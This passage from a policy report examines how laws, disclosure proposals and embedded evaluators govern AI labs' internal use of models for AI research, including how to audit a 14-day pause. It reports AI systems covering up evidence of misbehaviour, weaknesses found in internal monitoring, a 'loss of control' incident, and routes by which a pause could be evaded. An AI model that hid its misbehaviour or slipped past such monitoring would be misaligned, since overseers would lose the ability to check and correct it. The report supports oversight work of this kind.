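| Meaning of "deploy" | Make a model available to a third party | The same | The same |
| Framework must cover internal use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
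| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In all three states, a company that gives a model only to its own staff has not deployed it, so it does not have to publish the transparency report required at deployment. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly defines "deploy" as "to use a foundation model" as well as to make one available to others. Under that definition, every duty that applies at deployment would also apply when a company's own researchers start using a model.

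New York and Illinois have a rule that resembles a permit for internal use. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amendment that produced the final RAISE Act, does not let a large developer "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Running a model for staff in a New York office would presumably count as operating it. But the statement mainly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the state cannot use it to judge whether the model is safe. The fine for not filing one is $1,000 a day. The bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar requirement from 1 January 2027.

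The new office that will administer New York's RAISE Act can make rules, including further reporting requirements. The state could therefore ask for more detail about internal research use without passing another law.

The largest addition in Illinois is a yearly audit by an auditor independent of the company, who gets the unredacted versions of its published documents. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, which include following its own framework. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. An audit can catch a company that promised to review internal use and didn't, but it does less about a company that promised little. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its thin SB 53 framework, because Anthropic designed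 it to be easy to pass.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice because the leading developers operate in all three states. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the Illinois law includes the summaries of internal-use risk. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that only each state's attorney general can enforce these laws. A rival or a member of the public who learned of a broken promise could not sue over it.

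The penalties are also far lower than lawmakers first planned. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million before passing SB 53. New York's original limits were ten times the current ones, at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

### Is a model that only its maker uses within the EU AI Act?

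The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not mention internal deployment as such. In the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (2026), Matteo Pistillo, who co-wrote Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors*, says it is an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but concludes that it could cover most of it.

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models that many systems run on. A system is a model together with the software that lets it act, such as an interface and access to files. Pistillo's most direct argument concerns systems. The Act applies to providers that put a system into service in the Union, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives a new coding agent to its own staff in Europe seems to fit this definition.

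Two other provisions could apply to the same company. One covers deployers located in the Union. The Act defines a deployer as anyone using an AI system under their own authority. The other provision covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it.

Suppose a Californian company has a research office in Paris. If the Paris staff use its internal agent, the first two provisions could apply. If only the Californian staff use the agent but the Paris office works with the results, the third could apply. If the company keeps both the agent and its results out of Europe, its internal use is probably outside the Act. A company could therefore probably avoid the Act by keeping its newest model from its European staff for a few months, though it would also have to withhold the research results.

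The Act is harder to apply to general-purpose models, because it covers them only once a company places them on the market. Pistillo considers whether that phrase could cover use in a company's own business, but doubts that this is its natural meaning. He finds a better argument in recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service. A model that does research needs access to code, computing power and tools, so it will almost always be part of a system.

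The same recital contains what may be the companies' best argument. It exempts a developer's own model if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to offering products or services to others, and if that use does not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that research on its next model qualifies because customers already have the current one. A regulator could reply that a company that sells models needs this research to offer the next one. Pistillo mentions the exemption only in a footnote, although the case for including AI research may depend on it. He notes that the European Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" among the examples of placing a model on the market. Given the recital, that example probably covers only processes that are essential to offering products or services to others, or that affect people's rights.

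Pistillo also argues from the Act's purpose. If the Act covered internal systems in general but not those that contain general-purpose models, it would regulate weaker internal AI and leave out the most capable kind. That would be odd for a law concerned with systemic risk, but a court might still decide that legislators were thinking only of models on the market.

### The research exemption

The Act exempts systems or models that a company develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo thinks this exemption is much too narrow to cover every AI that does AI research, because the company must have built the model or system specifically for science and must use it for nothing else. Companies also use most frontier models to write product code and answer staff questions, and later sell them.

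He also distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research. The Act mentions the two separately but defines neither, so he borrows a similar distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation. There, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production and improving the process. By analogy, work that makes models more capable or training more efficient would be product-oriented.

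Pistillo's examples of scientific research are interpretability and model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. On his reading, the exemption would cover much safety research but not capabilities research. This is close to the rule discussed earlier that exempts projects by what they produce, and it would be just as hard to apply to a project that does both safety and capabilities research.

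The comparison with chemicals is only an analogy, and the preamble to another EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, instead calls for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. If courts applied that reading to the AI Act, much of a company's research could count as scientific, though the model would still need to have no other purpose.

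Companies could also try to meet the sole-purpose test by building a general-purpose model into an agent that only does research. The exemption covers "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether such an agent would qualify. If it met that test, its research would still have to count as scientific. An automated AI researcher like the one OpenAI plans for 2028 could be an agent of this kind.

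A separate exclusion covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Pistillo reads it as covering work before internal deployment, with the Act applying once staff start using the system. A test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face might therefore be excluded if the company had not yet deployed the model internally.

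### What the Code of Practice adds on automated AI research

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how companies can meet the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. It binds only companies that sign it. Its safety chapter lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk, so signatories must consider these capabilities for every model the chapter covers.

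Signatories must also describe in a model report how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They must outline how they plan to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. A company that used an earlier Claude or Gemini to improve its successor would have to say so in the report. The public may not see the whole report, but signatories to the Code must include information about research use that no American law specifically requires.

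Under the Code, signatories go ahead with the development, release or use of a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They must assess these risks over the model's whole life, including before release. These rules could require a company to keep a model from its own researchers, but the company decides which risks are acceptable.

A developer's duties before release are clearest for a model it later sells in Europe. They are uncertain for a model like OpenAI's Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never intended to release, because the Code's duties depend on the Act, which may not cover such a model.

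The Commission had not settled the question by May 2026, when Pistillo still called it open. Its guidelines are the closest it is known to have come to a position, and it is not known to have acted against any company over internal research use. Under Article 93 of the Act, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. If the Act covers internal use, the Commission might be able to limit that use by asking the provider to reduce such a risk. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are designed for models on the market.

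### The White House accord and proposals for a federal law

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). A company's internal controls could include rules on using its models for research, but no government could use the accord to stop such use, because it is not legally enforceable. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes the accord as relying largely on the companies to police themselves.

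A bill that senators were negotiating in September would go further, but only for release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on the talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat involved. Developers would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court.

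The draft's text was not public in mid-September, and its reported terms gave the government no power over internal use. The draft would also override state AI laws. If it overrode SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 entirely without replacing their rules on internal use, developers would have fewer duties before release than they have now.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. TechSpot reports that under the bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their frontier models. An evaluator who found a catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the model's release. To count as catastrophic, the damage would have to reach the same scale as in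 SB 53 and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading control.

As TechSpot describes it, the draft mentions internal use only to protect it, by barring any other federal department or agency from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Since the judge's decision concerns release, the draft as reported would give no part of the federal government a clear way to stop internal research use, and would rule out most ways that might otherwise exist.

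Amodei asked for much more on 30 November, about six weeks later. According to the Greek news site Infocom, he wants mandatory risk assessments for internal training and use as well as for release, with testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. Under his proposal, authorities could block a model's training or deployment if its abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. Regulators could also block an internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, so his is the only one of these proposals that would clearly let a government stop internal research use. His proposed 60 to 90 day waiting period would delay such use even if regulators had not found a risk.

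He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, so the state rules on internal use would stay in force. Companies would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they followed the new rules. Infocom reports that Anthropic has already begun to assess risks when it trains models and uses them internally.

How far this power would reach into AI research depends on what regulators count as a risk. If they used a definition like SB 53's, they would need evidence that a particular internal use could lead to an attack, a weapon or a loss of control. A model that passed tests for those risks would remain in use even if it doubled the pace of research, unless the law's capability limits also covered the ability to do AI research.

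## Can outsiders tell whether a company keeps an internal pause?

Outsiders can tell only from records the company controls. To check a pause on research use, they need to know which model is running, on how much computing power, for which research, and when that use began. For Anthropic's 14-day rule, they also need to know the day training ended. Six people from METR have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026, and they could probably catch an open breach. Capabilities research labelled as safety work would be much harder to catch.

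### Why release leaves traces and internal use does not

When a company releases a model, it announces a name and usually a price, customers start using the model, and researchers run benchmarks on it. If the company had promised to hold the model back until June but sold it in May, someone would notice, and a single customer with access could prove the breach.

Staff reach an internal model through the company's own network. Outsiders can estimate roughly how many chips a company has from the size of a data centre, but they can't tell which model the chips are running or what it is being used for. Later benchmark scores don't help either. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before is far too uncertain to reveal two weeks of early use.

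It is also harder to confirm that a company kept a pause than to prove that it broke one, because a single log entry can prove that staff used a model too early, but ruling that out requires complete records from every cluster where they could have used it.

The dates outsiders have so far are too imprecise to show whether a company kept a 14-day rule. METR's November assessment gave the month or months in which training of Anthropic's three unreleased models ended. If a model's training ended in September and researchers began using it on 5 October, they waited between 5 and 34 days, so they may or may not have kept the rule. METR also recorded when most employees got each model, but a small research team could have had it weeks earlier. The Indian Express quotes METR's understanding that the codenames Anthropic gave it differ from the ones the company uses internally, so an evaluator could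 not simply search the company's logs for "Model 3".

### What companies have told outsiders

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute published companies' answers to a survey that included questions about internal use. The table of answers covers OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai (a Chinese developer), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Some of the five companies left questions blank.

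One question was whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. OpenAI appears to have answered after, and another company answered before. A third answered that all outside tests for situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks came before.

The institute also asked what level of safety testing each company required for broad internal deployment. OpenAI chose none of the options and instead cited the duty in its Preparedness Framework to safeguard models at the Critical level during development. That duty does not cover models below Critical, and OpenAI said it had no models at that level. Another company had no formal requirements for internal deployment, and a third required the same testing effort as for external deployment.

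One company reported logging all internal use and keeping the logs for at least 30 days. If it kept them for only 30 days, an evaluator who first looked on day 45 would find no logs from a 14-day wait that began on day 1. No company selected the options for analysing all internal interactions or for live monitoring, though one wrote that its safeguards depended on the product and the kind of harm.

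These are the companies' own reports, and nobody outside is known to have checked them. They are also a year old, and OpenAI has since made its monitoring much wider and introduced a safety review before everyday internal use.

The companies disclosed more in 2026. For example, Anthropic reported in September that it had recently devoted about 6% of its research and development computing power to safety work, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. But a detailed self-report can still fail to convince a reader who has seen more. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR, which had also read non-public material, wrote in the original version of its May review that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

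### A proposal for what to disclose

The most detailed proposal for such reports comes from Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* They define an internally deployed model by its work. It is any model that does privileged tasks inside the company, such as AI research, evaluating models or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. They list questions in four categories and consider what disclosure would achieve and what it could cost:

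| Category | Examples of what to disclose | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to public models; scores on research benchmarks; share of computing power for running models that goes to internal ones | Shows sudden jumps and the pace of progress | Reveals strategy; may push rivals to speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that an expert reviews | Shows which uses are risky and how far an accident could spread | Reveals working methods; may bring bad publicity |
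| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; results of misalignment tests | Lets experts find weaknesses | Helps attackers or a misaligned model avoid the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how the company reviews its rules | Shows whether the company has planned for the main dangers | Embarrasses the company; may discourage it from looking closely at itself |

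Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They want a new report whenever internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. These reports could draw on the confidential summaries that companies must already send to California.

Charnock and colleagues' proposal would make internal use much easier to understand, but it would not let outsiders check whether a company had kept a waiting period. They considered asking how long each internal model had been in use but left that out because they thought other questions mattered more. A company could therefore answer everything in their table without disclosing the date its researchers started using a model.

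They also acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify the answers. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. But that risk deters a company only if contrary evidence is likely to come out, and this is much less likely when only the company's own staff have used the model.

Some disclosures can show what a company does before it uses a model internally. Charnock and colleagues cite as good practice the 24-hour period of alignment tests that Anthropic held before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not require this step, so outsiders know about it only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

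### METR's staff inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside expert who checks a developer's safety claims with access close to an employee's. Before this arrangement, METR depended on what Anthropic gave it. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic wrote that it aimed to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs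 indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (how the neural network is built) are off limits. Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share such details when they matter enough. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

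Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require METR to redact narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted information. These terms followed a dispute in which, according to an earlier Reuters report cited by CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

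Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company is developing three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier.

METR's staff could probably detect an open breach of the waiting period, such as Anthropic giving a new model to all its researchers on day 3, because many employees would know about it and METR's access is meant to be close to theirs. METR's publication rights also appear broad enough for it to tell the public about such a breach. But Anthropic announced the waiting period six weeks after METR's team arrived and is not known to have asked the team to check compliance. The Italian news site Punto Informatico reported that more details of Anthropic's measures would follow.

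Anthropic also chooses its evaluators, which limits their independence. It compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but those examiners work for a regulator, while METR's staff were invited by Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab".

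### OpenAI's narrower version

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that assessors may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives the terms:

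| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A second, broader assessment of monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope |
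| Transluce | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks; may not publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo's work comes closest to covering internal use, because it will examine whether models have tried to subvert safeguards during use by staff. But, as Mowshowitz points out, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The four also arrived more than six weeks after OpenAI ended its 11-day September pause, and no outsider is known to have confirmed that the company stopped its models' use of tools during that pause.

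Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Apollo may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

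The rule about approved staff matters for a pause because an employee who knew of a breach would have to report it to an outsider with OpenAI listening. That employee might also think of the three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. All three see the November programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

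A court could eventually see more than the assessors do. California sued OpenAI in November, and the attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. If the case reaches discovery, the state could ask OpenAI for records of internal use. No other large developer was known to have matched Anthropic's arrangement by the start of December, although the White House accord commits its signatories to using outside auditors or evaluators.

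### Checking a 14-day wait

Suppose Anthropic finishes training a new model, Model B, on 1 March, so the waiting period runs until 15 March. To confirm that Model B did no capabilities research in that time, an evaluator would need at least these records:

| Record | What it would show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs and a fingerprint of the final weights | When the 14 days began | Use of an earlier, nearly finished version |
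| A list of all copies and models derived from Model B | Every form in which staff could use it | A smaller model trained on Model B's answers under another name |
| Access permissions with dates | Who could use it, and from when | People who used a colleague's access |
| A log of every request, with the user or agent and the project | What staff asked it to do | Requests with a false or vague project label |
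| Chip-hours for every job | Whether the logs account for all the computing power | Small jobs inside large ones |
| Approvals for exempt projects | Why each project counted as safety research | Projects that changed after approval |
| Changes to training code and data, with their origin | Whether Model B contributed to its successor | Ideas that a person copied by hand |

The evaluator would start with the chip-hours, since the other checks are only useful if the list of jobs is complete. A cluster of 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in 14 days. If the logged jobs and idle time add up to 32.9 million, Anthropic would have to explain the missing 700,000, or about 2%. The evaluator could also compare safety research's share of computing power during the wait with its usual share. A jump from 6% to 15% would be suspicious, but a rise to 7% could easily be normal variation.

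The evaluator would then look at the jobs themselves. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions on its main platform in August, which is about 450 million in two weeks, or 75 million for each of METR's six people. Reading them all is impossible, but a random sample of jobs may be enough. If a fraction *q* of Model B's exempt jobs are really capabilities research, the chance that a sample of *n* jobs includes at least one of them is

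$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^{n}$$

If 1% of the jobs are mislabelled, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Each evaluator would check 50 jobs, so Krell's objection is weaker for a narrow question like this one than for a review of the whole company.

The formula assumes that evaluators recognise every mislabelled job they check. If they recognise only one in five, the chance of finding at least one falls to 45%, and they would need to check about 1,500 jobs to get back to 95%. A random sample is also likely to miss a single important job, such as the experiment that led to a better training method.

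AI could read far more of the logs than people can. Anthropic did something similar for its August risk report, giving Claude Mythos 5 access to Slack channels, internal documents and code and asking whether the draft omitted or misrepresented what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web, and opened with the caveat that a Claude model was reviewing Anthropic's own assessment. An evaluator checking a waiting period should at least avoid using Model B to review its own logs.

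The logs may also be incomplete through no fault of the company. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended that companies protect their logging tools as carefully as their most important security systems.

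Some capabilities research could go unnoticed even if the logs are complete and honest. Suppose that on 6 March a safety team testing for dangerous abilities asks Model B how a model might try to improve its own training. This is a reasonable safety question, but Model B's answer includes a promising new training method. A researcher reads the answer and has the older Model A write the code and run the experiments, which the rule allows. Model B's work would be logged as exempt and Model A's as ordinary research, even though Model B contributed to its successor during the wait.

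The evaluator's best chance of catching this comes when Anthropic trains the successor. The evaluator could take each change in the training method and look for the document or conversation where the idea first appeared. This could take months and would work only if researchers kept good notes. Anthropic also withholds model architecture from METR's team by default, so if Model B's idea was a better architecture, the evaluators might never see the change they needed to trace.
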